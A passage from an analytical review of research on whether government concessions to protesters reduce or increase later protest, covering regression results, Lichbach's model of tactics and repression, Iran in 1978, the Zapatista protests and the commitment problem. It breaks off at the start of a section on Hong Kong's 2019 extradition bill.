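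Each observation is a week of protest in one cell. Leuschner and Hellmeier asked how the number of concessions in that week relates to the number of protest events in the cell during the following week. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts in which most values are small and a few are very large. Its coefficients are logarithms, so the number of expected events is multiplied by e raised to the coefficient. Their preferred coefficient for one concession is 0.334:

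e^0.334 ≈ 1.40

Each concession is therefore associated with about 40% more protest events the next week than the model would otherwise predict. The standard error is 0.045, which gives a range of roughly 28% to 53%.

| What the model allows for | Coefficient (standard error) | More protest per concession |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.427 (0.022) | 53% |
| Size, violence and demands, plus fixed differences between places and between years | 0.334 (0.045) | 40% |
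| All of these, plus recent protest and conditions in the country | 0.314 (0.060) | 37% |
| Size, violence, demands and recent protest, comparing weeks in the same place and year | 0.324 (0.062) | 38% |

The estimate barely changes when the model includes the basic features of the protest, which suggests that the differences Leuschner and Hellmeier could measure aren't biasing it much. The protests may still have differed in persistence in ways that only the protesters or the secret police knew about.

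Protest usually shrinks in the week after a concession. "40% more" means that it shrinks less than after a week without one. In the simplest of the four models, the expected number of protest events in a cell the following week is 0.27 without a concession and 0.41 with one. The average week in the sample had about 1.7 events, so protest mostly dies down within a week in both cases. The difference of 0.14 events is one extra protest for every seven concessions.

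At least three-quarters of these episodes did not reach a second week, since the 1,194 episodes supply only 1,495 weeks of observations. The longest episode in the data, in Mexico in 1991, lasted 49 days, and one in Syria in 2012 lasted 43. The government made no concessions during either, but governments made more than one in several other long episodes.

The way Leuschner and Hellmeier count concessions could have produced part of the result. They add up all the concessions in a week, so a week with five protests can have up to five concessions. Weeks with many protests also tend to be followed by other weeks with many protests. They control for the number of participants but not for the number of protests in the current week, so the concession total may partly reflect how many protests took place.

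They answer this objection well. The results are similar when they replace the total with the share of the week's protests that won a concession, which doesn't grow automatically with the number of protests, and when they record only whether the government conceded at all that week.

Weekly totals can also miss protest in the first few days after a concession. If the government concedes on a Monday and thousands of people celebrate, or march for more, on the Wednesday, both events can fall in the same week, but the outcome covers only the following week. Carey found that reactions to hostile acts were most intense in the first few days.

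### Before and after the first concession

Leuschner and Hellmeier acknowledge that governments might concede to the protests they expect to last, so they also used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in protest after the first concession in each episode with the change over the same period in places without a concession. A city that always has more protests than others, or a month in which protest rises everywhere, should not affect the result.

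Without further controls, the first concession is associated with 1.04 more protest events a week (standard error 0.48), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2. Adding controls for the features of the protest and for recent protest lowers the estimate to 0.38 (standard error 0.21). The interval then runs from slightly below zero to about 0.8, so the result is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

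The drop in the estimate matters as much as its loss of statistical significance. Almost two-thirds of the apparent effect disappeared when Leuschner and Hellmeier controlled for differences they could measure, and unmeasured differences might explain some or all of the rest.

On the other hand, the controls may have removed part of the concession's effect, because they include the size of protests and the amount of recent protest in the weeks after the first concession. If the concession drew bigger crowds, and those crowds led to further protests, then holding crowd size fixed leaves out that part of the effect. The true effect could be above or below 0.38.

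Most episodes ended within a week, which is too short to compare protest before and after a concession. The comparison therefore depends on the minority of longer episodes, together with other episodes in the same places.

The design also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the concession, protest would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Leuschner and Hellmeier discuss this assumption in an appendix, but nobody can directly check what would have happened. It would fail if governments tend to concede just as a protest is gathering strength, and there is some reason to fear that they do. Klein and Regan scored the Iranian protests of December 2017 and January 2018 day by day, and found that the authorities went from arrests to beatings to shooting within days as the crowds and demands grew, then eased off as the protests subsided. That government responded with force,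 but one that responds as quickly with concessions would violate the assumption.

Leuschner and Hellmeier say they are more confident in the results because the estimates are similar in size to those in the main models. This is a mistake, because the numbers are in different units and agree only in being positive. The 0.38 is a number of protest events, while the 0.334 is a logarithm that corresponds to a 40% increase. The two would match in size only where about one protest was otherwise expected the next week. That may be true of the busiest episodes, but the average is far lower.

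### What the 40% could be measuring

In many of the events counted as concessions, the government may not have conceded anything. Neutral responses, such as calls for mediation, are the most common type of concession in Leuschner and Hellmeier's sample, and protesters won full accommodation in at most about 50 of the 2,587 events. Butcher and Pinckney used the same dataset but left out neutral responses, and found concessions on only about 3% of protest days, compared with 20% of events in Leuschner and Hellmeier's study. They also studied different countries and included strikes, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that neutral responses make up a large part of the 20%.

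An average over such different responses could hide a fall in protest after some of them. Suppose 60% of the recorded concessions were neutral and protest rose by 70% after them, while it fell by 5% after the other 40%. The average would be a rise of 40%. Someone who read only that average would advise governments against all concessions, including those that had reduced protest.

Leuschner and Hellmeier also estimated the effect of each type of concession separately, but every type except the neutral one was so rare that the estimates were too uncertain to use. They say that this part of the analysis offers only limited insight. Their main result may therefore mostly describe what happens when a government opens talks or calls in a mediator. Continued protest would not be surprising then, because nothing has been settled and protests strengthen the position of the protesters' negotiators.

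The data also omit some real concessions. In April 2011, President Assad of Syria promised to lift a state of emergency that had been in force for 48 years. Butcher and Pinckney point out that NAVCO 3 doesn't record this as a concession, because the news reports did not tie it to a particular protest. The only Syrian concession it records between March and October 2011 is the release of several activists after a hunger strike. So a week in which the government made one of the largest promises of the uprising can be counted as a week without a concession. Such omissions could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on how people reacted to the missing promises.

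The result may not hold in other periods, because the number of events peaks in 2011 and 2012, during the Arab uprisings. Governments were falling, people were watching protests in neighbouring countries, and a concession might have looked like the start of a collapse. Leuschner and Hellmeier control for each year's general level of protest, and in one model for the level in each place in each year, but we can't tell from these controls whether a concession would have the same effect in a quieter decade.

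In some of these cases, the government that faced the later protests wasn't the one that had conceded. NAVCO 3 counts the resignation of President Mubarak of Egypt in February 2011 as a concession. Anyone who demonstrated in Cairo the following week was making demands of his successors. Since interim regimes made most of the concessions in Leuschner and Hellmeier's sample, many of the protesters were facing new and unsettled governments.

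Leuschner and Hellmeier's other checks mostly support the result. It holds when they allow pauses of up to 14, 21 or 29 days within an episode, instead of seven, and when they use other statistical models for counts. It also holds for whole countries with limits of 7, 14 and 21 days. The country-level check matters because protest could have risen in one city while falling elsewhere.

The exception is the country-level analysis with a 29-day limit, in which the estimate is no longer statistically significant. The researchers think that such a long window links unrelated protests. This is very likely in a large country, and it would obscure any real effect. But concessions could also have little effect on the country as a whole over a longer period, and the analysis doesn't show which explanation is correct.

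Leuschner and Hellmeier argue that people keep protesting after a concession because they don't trust autocrats to keep their promises. If so, concessions should bring more protest under the types of regime whose promises are least believable, but they found no difference between regime types. They could easily have missed a moderate difference, because they had only about 500 concessions to divide among the types, and most of those concessions were probably neutral. Their sample also contains no democracies, so they can't test their belief that this distrust is a worse problem in autocracies.

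Leuschner and Hellmeier also argue that a concession fails when protesters' demands are varied and shifting. In weeks with a concession, protesters were more likely to make at least two kinds of demand and to have changed their demands since the week before. This shows that concessions tend to come when demands are changing, as in Hong Kong in 2019. Testing the theory would require comparing how often protest continues after concessions made while demands are changing with how often it continues after those made while demands are stable. They say their data did not allow a more thorough test of the mechanism.

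The hardest remaining problem is that governments may concede because they expect protest. Suppose a transport union tells the labour ministry on Tuesday that its members will march every day next week. The ministry offers a small pay rise on Wednesday, the members reject it, and the marches go ahead. The data would show a concession followed by a week of protest, though the union had planned every march before the offer. Controlling for past protest wouldn't help, because the ministry was reacting to marches that hadn't happened yet. Leuschner and Hellmeier acknowledge that they cannot rule out such cases. They had nothing like Butcher and Pinckney's Fridays, an outside influence that makes some governments concede for reasons unrelated to the protest they expect.

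Their study is still good evidence against the assumption that a concession ends a protest. If concessions reliably sent people home within days, there should be fewer protests in the week after a concession than after a week without one, and selection would have to be strong to turn that decrease into a 40% increase. The evidence that concessions cause additional protest is much weaker, because a modest amount of selection or anticipation could produce one extra protest for every seven concessions.

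No one seems to have independently replicated Leuschner and Hellmeier's result with different event data by the end of 2026. The closest recent work points the other way, with de Vogel and Sun treating it as established that concessions can demobilise protesters in autocracies. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because de Vogel and Sun are concerned with how many people turn out, while Leuschner and Hellmeier count events. Both would be correct about the same protest if the moderates went home after a promise and the radicals held one more rally before giving up.

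## Concessions combined with repression

Governments often arrest or shoot protesters in the same weeks they make concessions to them. Leuschner and Hellmeier's estimate of 40% more protest is an average over concessions made with and without repression. If repression changes how people react to a concession, that average may describe neither situation well.

Some of the earliest work on concessions came from researchers who were really interested in repression and could not make sense of their results.

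### Contradictory findings on repression

Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, pointed out that statistical studies had treated dissent as a simple reaction to government actions and had reached contradictory results, with more repression sometimes accompanying less dissent and sometimes more. The disagreement continued after Lichbach's article. Pierskalla's *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* cites Hibbs (1973) for a negative effect of repression on dissent and Muller and Opp (1986) for a positive one. Muller and Weede (1990) found an inverted U, with dissent highest at moderate levels of repression.

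One problem was that researchers added up repression and dissent over long periods, from a month to ten years, and then correlated the totals. If police arrest 500 people in a year with 20 marches, you can't tell from the totals whether the arrests came before or after the marches.

Lichbach explained the mixed findings on repression by arguing that researchers had left out what the government was willing to concede. Later researchers have proposed explanations that don't involve concessions. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* uses data from Chechnya and 71 countries to argue that government violence increases opposition until it passes a threshold, beyond which the opposition can no longer recruit. The threshold varies from place to place, so the same amount of violence could increase opposition in one country and suppress it in another. *Censorship and the Impact of Repression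 on Dissent* argues that the effect depends on whether people can learn about the violence, and that violence is more likely to increase support for the opposition where people have alternative media.

### Lichbach's model of a protest group

In Lichbach's model, a group that wants a certain result from the government chooses the least burdensome combination of nonviolent and violent action that will achieve it. Pierskalla explains that the model comes from the economic theory of the firm. A factory owner who has to make 1,000 chairs, for example, chooses the cheapest combination of workers and machines, and uses more machines if wages rise. For the group, repression makes an action more burdensome, and the government's willingness to concede determines how much the action achieves.

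Suppose a group wants concessions worth 120. The government concedes 4 for each march and 2 for each attack, and the group begins with 20 marches and 20 attacks. (These values are fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In a fuller version, each extra march or attack would win less than the one before, which is why a group would use both.) The government then cracks down on one tactic, and the group carries out ten fewer of those actions.

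| What the government does | Marches | Attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crackdown | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cracks down on marches | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Cracks down on attacks | 25 | 10 | 35 |

If the group holds ten fewer marches, it loses 40 and needs 20 more attacks to make up the loss. It needs only five more marches to replace the 20 it loses by carrying out ten fewer attacks.

Lichbach derives three propositions from the full model. The first is that when a government increases its repression of nonviolent action, the group uses less nonviolent action and turns to violence instead, as in the second row of the table.

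According to the second proposition, whether total dissent rises or falls depends on the government's policy on concessions. In the example, the change in the total is

actions given up × (value of the repressed tactic ÷ value of its substitute − 1)

If repression makes the group give up 10 marches, the total number of actions changes by 10 × (4 ÷ 2 − 1), an increase of 10. If the group gives up 10 attacks instead, the total changes by 10 × (2 ÷ 4 − 1), a decrease of 5. Repression increases total dissent when it targets the more effective tactic, because the group then needs more than one substitute for every action it gives up.

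The third and best-known proposition is that consistent policies reduce dissent and inconsistent ones increase it. The example suggests this is because an inconsistent government punishes the behaviour it rewards. A government that concedes mostly to marches and then breaks up marches faces 50 actions, compared with 35 if it concedes to marches and represses attacks.

Consistency in this sense doesn't guarantee peace. Suppose a government conceded 4 for each attack and 2 for each march, and cracked down on marches. The total would also fall from 40 to 35, but 25 of those 35 actions would be attacks.

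Under this model, earlier studies could have disagreed because they counted different kinds of dissent. In the second row of the table, a researcher who counted only marches would conclude that repression had halved dissent, while one who counted only attacks in the same country would conclude that repression had doubled it.

A serious weakness of this example is that the group always wants 120. If the government doubled what it conceded for each action, ten marches and ten attacks would be enough, and dissent would fall by half. The example therefore produces the satisfaction effect by construction, and it excludes the learning effect because the group already knows what each action will win and never asks for more. A real group that found marches won twice as much might start asking for 300.

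Pierskalla objects that only the protesters make a choice in Lichbach's model. A government that understood how they would respond would pick the policy that suited it best, so every observed compromise or escalation would be the government's best choice. It would then be hard to explain why any government followed an inconsistent policy. One possible explanation is that governments aren't single decision-makers. A minister may offer talks while a police chief who answers to somebody else orders arrests.

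### Iran in the year before the Shah left

Karen Rasler's 1996 study of Iran is an early statistical test of concessions and repression together. It covers the year before the Shah left the country and relates the amount of violent and nonviolent protest to repression, concessions, strikes and the spread of protest to new places.

Rasler used Poisson regression, which predicts a count, such as the number of protests in a period, from other variables. It resembles the negative binomial method that Leuschner and Hellmeier used but, unlike that method, assumes that counts vary around their expected value by no more than chance would produce. Protests tend to come in bursts, which violates this assumption, so a Poisson model can make estimates look more precise than they are unless the researcher corrects for the extra variation.

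Researchers separate immediate effects from delayed ones by including lags, the values of a variable from earlier periods. Rasler found that repression reduced protest in the short term but increased it in the long term, because protest spread geographically. Suppose there are ten protests a week in each of five cities. A crackdown halves the number in each city, so the total falls from 50 to 25. Some weeks later, protests have spread to ten more cities, with five a week in each. The total is now 75, although the crackdown still appears to be working in the first five cities.

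Concessions also increased protest. They sped up mass strikes in the cities, and the strikes led to more opposition activity across the country. Both concessions and strikes helped protest spread to new places. Rasler concluded that concessions, strikes and the spread of protest reinforced one another, and that relations between groups mattered a great deal.

If that is right, the people who respond to a concession may not be the ones who won it. If a concession to demonstrators in one city encouraged workers in another to strike, Leuschner and Hellmeier's grid-square models would not capture that effect.

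Leuschner and Hellmeier cite Rasler's study as evidence that concessions can lead to violent mobilisation when they are inconsistent and mixed with repression. Other writers cite it as evidence for the learning effect, arguing that the Shah's concessions raised people's expectations of what they could win together. The two readings differ on what would have happened if the Shah had made the same concessions but stopped the repression. The concessions might have calmed people if the first reading is right, but under the second they would still have encouraged protest, and perhaps more of it, since marching would have been safer.

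It is hard to tell from the Iranian data which is right, because one ruler used both policies within a single year. A proper test would compare concessions made alongside repression with similar concessions made without it.

Shared trends can also produce a misleading correlation. In the last year of a failing regime, protests, strikes and concessions may all become more frequent. If each grew by 10% a week for separate reasons, a rise in concessions one week would always be followed by a rise in strikes the next, even if neither affected the other. Using lags establishes which came first but doesn't remove this problem.

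If Rasler's estimates for Iran are roughly right, concessions don't always calm protest, and they can increase it through strikes, a route researchers can look for elsewhere. But one revolution can't show how often this happens. Researchers study Iran because the opposition won, and a study of Iran alone leaves out rulers who combined concessions with repression and survived. Morocco's government did so in 2011, and the February 20 Movement demobilised relatively peacefully.

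### What dissidents do after repression

Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested Lichbach's and Rasler's ideas on Peru and Sri Lanka. To avoid the problem of totals over long periods, Moore arranged events as a sequence of moves. For example, if dissidents marched and the police arrested them, Moore looked at whether the dissidents next marched again or attacked. A program partly converted ordinary event data into these sequences, and the resulting files needed editing by hand.

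The results support Lichbach's theory that dissidents switch between nonviolence and violence when the state represses whichever they are using. They do not support Rasler's claim that repression reduces dissent at first and increases it later, or Dipak Gupta's theory that the type of regime determines how dissidents respond.

This is good evidence for Lichbach's first proposition but little evidence for or against the third. In the table above, the group switches tactics after either crackdown, but total dissent rises after only one. So Moore could be right about switching even if inconsistent policies had no effect on total dissent.

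Peru and Sri Lanka also had armed rebellions, so dissidents who gave up on marching had a violent organisation to join. Switching to violence may be much harder where no such organisation exists.

The evidence against Rasler is weaker than it looks. A sequence shows the order of moves but not the time between them, so the next move might come the following morning or two months later. Rasler's delayed effect depended on protest having time to spread to new places, so a test based on the order of moves may miss it. The delayed effect may also have been peculiar to Iran.

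### Daily data from nine countries

Carey's daily data show in what order and how quickly each side reacts. They cover Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Venezuela, Nigeria, Zaire and Zimbabwe.

Her vector autoregressions use one equation for each kind of behaviour. A very simple version with invented numbers would be:

protest today = 0.5 × protest yesterday + 0.2 × repression yesterday

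repression today = 0.3 × protest yesterday + 0.4 × repression yesterday

Suppose there has been no protest, and the government carries out 10 units of repression. The equations predict 2 units of protest the next day, then 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0. Repression meanwhile falls to 4, 2.2, 1.4 and 1.0. Part of the second day's protest is a response to the original repression, and part continues the first day's protest. The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which side is reacting to which, because the data determine every number in the equations.

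The method measures prediction, which is not quite the same as causation, since police may make arrests because they know a march is coming.

Carey found that in most of the cases where protest led to repression, repression also led to protest. Democracies responded to dissent with coercion more often than non-democracies did, though usually less severely.

Schrodt and Yilmaz found a more one-sided relationship in Agence France-Presse reports on the Middle East. They measured how strongly each side's actions correlated with the other side's earlier actions. Repression clearly followed dissent in most of the cases they could analyse, but protest clearly followed repression only in those involving Palestinian Islamist groups. The region and method both differ from Carey's, so either could explain the disagreement. There were too few reports to analyse Jordan or Kuwait properly.

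In her own summary of her results, Carey reports that cooperation by the state tended to bring cooperation from dissidents, and vice versa, but that these links were weaker than the ones between hostile acts. Later authors disagree about what she found on accommodation, and some credit her instead with showing that it increases protest, mostly in autocracies.

The two accounts could both be true, because a movement can cooperate and protest at the same time. A union might agree to talks and still march to strengthen its bargaining position. But Carey's study covers only nine countries, so a finding about autocracies would depend on very few cases, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile all became democracies during the period. The study is much better evidence that each side responds quickly to the other than that concessions encourage protest.

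A standard vector autoregression also doesn't test whether inconsistency matters. It adds the effect of yesterday's concessions to the effect of yesterday's repression, with no separate term for the two together. Suppose a movement would hold 10 protests next week if the government did nothing, 8 after a concession alone, and 12 after repression alone. Adding the two effects predicts 10 protests after both. If there were actually 15, the extra 5 would be the effect of combining them, which a test of inconsistency needs to measure.

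### A mixed policy or a concession under pressure

Even with such a term, a researcher would need to know why the government combined the two policies. Moore's *Repression of Dissent* (2000) models a state that looks for the least burdensome combination of accommodation and repression, much as Lichbach's group does with its tactics. A state that has just accommodated dissidents switches to repression if they protest again, and one that has just repressed them switches to accommodation. Moore found that the Peruvian and Sri Lankan governments fitted this pattern well.

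Leuschner and Hellmeier point out that this switching might help to end protest. If people expect the government to turn to repression when a concession doesn't satisfy them, they have a reason to accept the concession and stop protesting. Protesters might find such a government predictable even though it would look inconsistent in the data.

Switching also makes the effect of a mixed policy very hard to measure, because continued protest itself produces a mixed policy. Suppose a government alternates between repression and concession each time a movement protests again, and each of 100 movements has a 50% chance of giving up after any response, whether repression or concession. About 50 movements give up after one response, so their records show only repression or only concession. The rest receive at least two responses, so their records show both.

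In this example, the movements that face a mixed policy average three protests, and the others protest once. The mixed policy has no effect on the amount of protest, but a researcher might conclude that inconsistency triples it. A version of this selection problem affects all studies of concessions, but it is worse for mixed policies because a government can't mix its responses until a protest has lasted long enough to receive two of them.

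A better comparison would start from the second protest. Among movements that protested again after the government repressed them once, a researcher could compare those that then received a concession with those that were repressed again. This would remove the false effect in the example, but governments might still concede at that point to the movements they fear most. Such concessions, made because repression had failed, would be followed by more protest even if people didn't mind the inconsistency.

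Researchers also need to decide how to measure inconsistency, because at least two reasonable measures can give different results. One is how often the government changes its response, and another is the yearly totals of concessions and repression. A government that represses three protests in a year and then concedes to three has changed course once, while one that alternates over six protests has changed course five times. Both have yearly totals of three concessions and three acts of repression.

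The other measure, closer to Lichbach's, is whether the government punishes the same tactic that it rewards. This requires a record of what the protesters were doing each time. A government might concede to peaceful marchers and arrest people who throw petrol bombs, which is the kind of policy Lichbach expected to reduce dissent. In a dataset that records only "concession" and "repression", this would count as a mixed policy, and so would conceding to marchers whom the police are also beating. Grouping the two together could hide a real effect of either.

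In *Dissidents, Repression, and Inconsistency*, Cunningham and Beaulieu (2010) studied inconsistency in its own right. Their data and codebook are public, so other researchers can check how much any result depends on the measure. Other material for *Rethinking Violence* (2010), edited by Chenoweth and Lawrence, is also public.

The large cross-national datasets are poorly suited to this work. Mass Mobilization doesn't date the government's responses, and NAVCO 3's single scale can't record both responses when a government grants a demand while its police fire on the crowd. Researchers can recover some of these combinations by grouping NAVCO 3 events from the same week, but they will find few because the data include only about 650 direct concessions.

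The data therefore can't yet separate the effect of a mixed policy from the effect of conceding under pressure. There is reasonably good evidence, though from two countries, that dissidents change tactics when a government punishes the ones they are using. The claim that inconsistency itself increases protest rests mainly on Lichbach's reasoning and on one interpretation of events in Iran. This literature doesn't establish that a concession will backfire if a government has already used force, or that the concession would have worked if the government had never used force.

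## Partial, unrelated and broken concessions

Researchers may count freeing a prisoner, sacking a governor, lowering the price of electricity or dropping the law that set off the protests as a concession. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from studying different things. The rule that people protest when p × b exceeds c gives a reason to expect different kinds of concession to have different effects.

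| Kind of concession | Example | What remains to be won (b) | Sign that protest works (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand itself | Withdrawing an unpopular bill | Little, unless demands have grown | Strong |
| A procedural concession | Talks, an amnesty, a new governor | Nearly everything | Moderate |
| An unrelated benefit | Cheaper electricity during a protest about corruption | The whole demand, though people have less to be angry about | Weak, if nobody links it to the protest |
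| A temporary retreat | Cancelling a price rise and restoring it a year later | Little at first, then everything | Strong at first |

By this reasoning, procedural concessions are the most likely to increase protest, because they show that the government responds to pressure but leave nearly all of the protesters' demands unmet. Granting the demand itself should calm people most, but governments do this so rarely that there is hardly any evidence about it.

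Even among procedural concessions, results for one kind may not apply to another. New democratic institutions like those Woo and Conrad studied may give the opposition somewhere to organise for years, while a new governor only changes which official it can appeal to.

### Ten years of Zapatista protest

On 1 January 1994, an indigenous guerrilla group called the Zapatista National Liberation Army rose against the government in Chiapas, southern Mexico. The government declared a ceasefire twelve days later. For the next decade, villages and organisations that sympathised with the Zapatistas marched, blocked roads and occupied land and buildings, while the government alternated between talks and military build-up.

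In *Threats and Partial Concessions in the Exhaustion of the Zapatista Wave*, Inclán (2009) counted 1,491 protests in the 520 weeks from 1994 to 2003, mostly from reports in the national newspaper *La Jornada*. A protest had to involve at least three people and counted once, no matter how many days it lasted. The concessions included amnesties, the release of political prisoners, the replacement of ministers and governors, and promises to respond to the movement's demands. Inclán describes them all as partial or procedural rather than substantial.

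Inclán expected these concessions to increase protest in both the short and the long term, but the results were mixed. In one version of the model, a concession made without repression is associated with 53% fewer protests a week later (coefficient −0.755, standard error 0.396), but about 3.2 times as many six weeks later (coefficient 1.165, standard error 0.714). Inclán attributes this to the Zapatistas hoping for more at first, then resuming protest when they realised nothing more was coming.

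The estimates are too imprecise to support this interpretation, though it is plausible. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78% fewer protests to 2% more in the first week, and from 21% fewer to 13 times as many in the sixth.

Inclán's published article, *Repressive Threats, Procedural Concessions, and the Zapatista Cycle of Protests, 1994–2003*, doesn't repeat the finding. It uses a negative binomial model instead of the Poisson model, and the effects of concessions are negative both at first and after a delay, though neither is statistically significant. The delayed effect had been positive and significant in the Poisson model.

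The negative binomial model is a better choice for these data than a Poisson model. The average week had 2.9 protests, 211 weeks had none, and one week had 126. That single week is enough to make the variance about ten times the mean, far more than a Poisson model normally allows.

Inclán's study of Chiapas is probably too small to detect a moderate effect, although its published result is often taken to mean that procedural concessions made no difference. Leuschner and Hellmeier's 40% increase corresponds to a coefficient of 0.334. That is smaller than the standard error of 0.396 in Inclán's working paper, so concessions could easily have had an effect that large in Chiapas without it reaching statistical significance. The study is mainly evidence against a very large increase in protest.

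The findings on concessions combined with military pressure are even weaker. Inclán measured repression by the number of army positions and checkpoints, using yearly maps and reports. If that number changed once a year, the values for one week earlier and six weeks earlier would be the same in about 47 of 52 weeks, so the data can hardly separate immediate from delayed effects.

The working paper also misinterprets its coefficient of −0.979 for the combination of concessions and repression after six weeks. It concludes that the combination reduced protest in the long run, though it notes that the result isn't significant. But the coefficient shows only how far the combined effect falls short of the sum of the two separate effects. If the combination variable equals one when the government used both policies, the effect of a concession made alongside repression is 1.165 − 0.979 = 0.186, which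 is an increase in protest of about 20%. In the published article, the coefficient on the combination is positive and insignificant at both time points.

Talks can also create protest events directly. When the Zapatistas' negotiations with the government opened in San Andrés in April 1995, indigenous communities formed security cordons around the meetings. Marches also accompanied the talks. A dataset would show a procedural concession followed by a burst of activity, even if nobody had become angrier or more hopeful. Such events could inflate the apparent effect of mediation in Leuschner and Hellmeier's data.

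Protest in Chiapas ended in 2003. By then the government had reduced its military presence, but the movement had won little. Sympathisers told Inclán that the Zapatistas had grown tired of seeking the government's attention. The Zapatistas set up their own local authorities, the Councils of Good Government, and did not return to negotiations. The end of protest was a sign of neither satisfaction nor fear, and a government that only counted marches would have misunderstood it.

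### Benefits that nobody demanded

An unrelated benefit might avoid the learning effect. In the earlier worked example, a person put the chance of winning at 0.155 before the government conceded anything and 0.302 afterwards. If the government grants 20 of the 100 that this person wants, the expected gain from protesting rises from 15.5 to about 24 (0.302 × 80). If the government instead offers an unrelated benefit that makes the person care 20% less about the protest, and the chance of winning stays at 0.155, the expected gain falls to 12.4.

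Leuschner and Hellmeier cite Hummel (2019) as evidence that concessions of this kind, which Hummel calls sideways concessions, prevented protest from spreading in Kyrgyzstan. A research summary published with the book project *Uncertainty, Policy Flexibility, and International Resource Management in Post-Soviet Central Asia* describes the evidence as a survey experiment from October 2015, which tested whether such concessions make individuals less willing to protest. They did for some people, and the effect was strongest among those who were dissatisfied with the government and not optimistic about the country's future.

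These are probably the people a government most needs to keep from protesting, so the result matters even if the effect is small elsewhere. But the survey measured only what people said they would do. Whether a protest spreads also depends on who else turns up, which respondents can't see when they answer.

The experiment also leaves open whether Hummel is right that direct concessions can inspire further protest and that sideways ones are less likely to. To confirm this, a researcher would have to show that people who received an unrelated benefit expected less from future protest than people who won part of their demand. A fall in willingness to protest wouldn't be enough, because the benefit itself could account for all of it.

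Whether a concession encourages more protest depends largely on whether people connect it to earlier protest. If a government builds a road in a rebellious province the month after a riot, residents of the next province may conclude that they could get a road by rioting too. This is less likely if the government provides the benefit quietly or can credit it to something else.

In Hummel's other example, the governments of Central Asia used international cooperation over water and energy in the 2000s to ease discontent in particular regions. Different groups of the five countries signed or renewed 120 agreements between 2000 and 2010, and cooperation often lasted only a few months before one of them defected. A deal with a neighbour over river water doesn't look like giving in to protesters. But governments also make such deals for many other reasons, such as a dry year or a change in energy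 prices, so it is hard to tell how many were responses to protest.

### The commitment problem

Leuschner and Hellmeier think that protest often continues because people don't believe what the government has promised them. Their argument depends on four claims:

- The government can break its promise, and would gain by doing so.
- Protesters have no good way to punish it except by protesting again.
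- Restarting a protest is harder than continuing one.
- Continued protest makes the government more likely to keep its word.

If these are all true, a movement has good reason to stay in the streets until the government delivers. The strength of that reason depends on the numbers. Suppose a kept promise is worth 40 to a movement, and the government will keep it with probability 0.4 if people go home. Holding out for three more weeks sets the movement back by 15 and raises the probability to 0.8. If the government breaks its promise, whether or not people held out, the movement can restart the protest. Restarting sets it back by r and gives it a 50% chance of getting the 40 after all.

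Value of going home = (0.4 × 40) + 0.6 × (20 − r)

Value of holding out = (0.8 × 40) − 15 + 0.2 × (20 − r)

If restarting lowers the movement's payoff by 10, going home is worth 22 and holding out is worth 19, so the movement should go home even though the government will probably break its word. If restarting lowers the payoff by 20, going home is worth 16 and holding out is worth 17. The movement should hold out only if restarting lowers the payoff by more than 17.5.

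The example also shows how a doubtful promise could bring more protest than no promise. Before the government offered anything, three weeks of protest might have raised the chance of winning from zero to 0.155, which is worth about 6, less than the cost of 15. After the promise, people have something within reach that they can lose. The same three weeks now raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.8, which is worth 16, more than the cost, if the movement can't restart later. A promise that everyone considered worthless could not have this effect, because people would behave as if they had been offered nothing.

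The argument so far treats the movement as one decision-maker. But one person's presence barely changes whether the government keeps its word, so each protester may want the crowd to stay but prefer to go home. The commitment problem explains why a movement would benefit from continuing to protest, but not how it gets its members to stay.

#### Do governments break their promises?

De Vogel and Sun write that autocrats often renege on concessions once protest has died down. The Zapatistas experienced this when the Mexican government signed the San Andrés Accords on indigenous rights and culture in February 1996, then refused to recognise them in September.

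Governments break some kinds of promises more often than others, though. In Moscow from 2013 to 2018, the authorities were more likely to keep promises to poorly resourced protest campaigns if the promises settled a single dispute than if they would have limited what officials could do elsewhere. Cancelling one building project, for example, restricts a city much less than accepting that residents can veto projects in general. Protesters who win a small, local concession may therefore have little reason to check that the government keeps it.

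#### Is it hard to start again?

Leuschner and Hellmeier argue that organisers must win over bystanders again each time. That is surely true of many movements, but a broken promise can make it easier to win them over. After the Mexican government abandoned the San Andrés Accords, a movement with many aims had a single grievance that everyone understood, and recognition of the accords became the central demand of later pro-Zapatista demonstrations.

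Zapatista protest also recovered twice, though it never returned to its early peak. It fell sharply after December 1997, when anti-Zapatista villagers killed 45 sympathisers in Acteal, but then resumed at a lower level. It revived again around the 2000 elections. Inclán's data don't show how hard it was for organisers to revive the protests.

Restarting protest is probably easier for people who already meet often. The Friday protesters in Butcher and Pinckney's study could gather at the mosque every week whether or not a campaign was under way, but a crowd that came together once over a shocking event has no such routine. The commitment problem should therefore keep protest going longest where people have few other chances to organise, though nobody seems to have tested this.

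#### Does staying in the streets protect the promise?

The Moscow campaigns offer some evidence against this claim. If continued protest had protected promises, the authorities should have reneged more often when a campaign demobilised after the concession. They were less likely to renege in those cases, although demobilisation made only a limited difference to promises that would have constrained officials elsewhere.

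This may be another case of selection. People are more likely to go home when the promise looks sincere, or when workers have already started taking down the fence around the building site. In that case, the promise would have led protesters to go home, and the government would have kept it whether or not they stayed. Still, the pattern does not support the idea that protesters had to keep protesting to get what the government had promised.

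#### Do elections or courts solve the problem?

Leuschner and Hellmeier point out that citizens in a democracy can punish a broken promise at the next election. But this requires enough voters to remember the promise and care about it more than anything else on the ballot. Protesters are often a small minority, and the next election may be years away.

Mexico shows that an election can revive an abandoned promise, but that even a sincere president may be unable to deliver it without the legislature's votes. In 2000, after four years of protest had failed to revive the accords, voters elected Vicente Fox, the first president from outside the party that had ruled the country for decades. Fox supported a bill based on the accords and dismantled seven military positions near the Zapatista region. Congress then passed a diluted version of the bill, which the Zapatistas regarded as another betrayal.

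A court may be able to enforce a promise that has legal force, such as a statute or a signed contract, but usually not a minister's assurance on television. In an autocracy, the judge may also answer to the government that made the promise. The best way for a government to make a concession credible may therefore be to carry it out quickly, before protesters have to decide whether to trust it.

### Hong Kong's extradition bill

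In June 2019, Hong Kong's government suspended its extradition bill, which meant it could still pass the bill later. When protests continued, the government withdrew the bill completely in September, but that didn't end the protests either.

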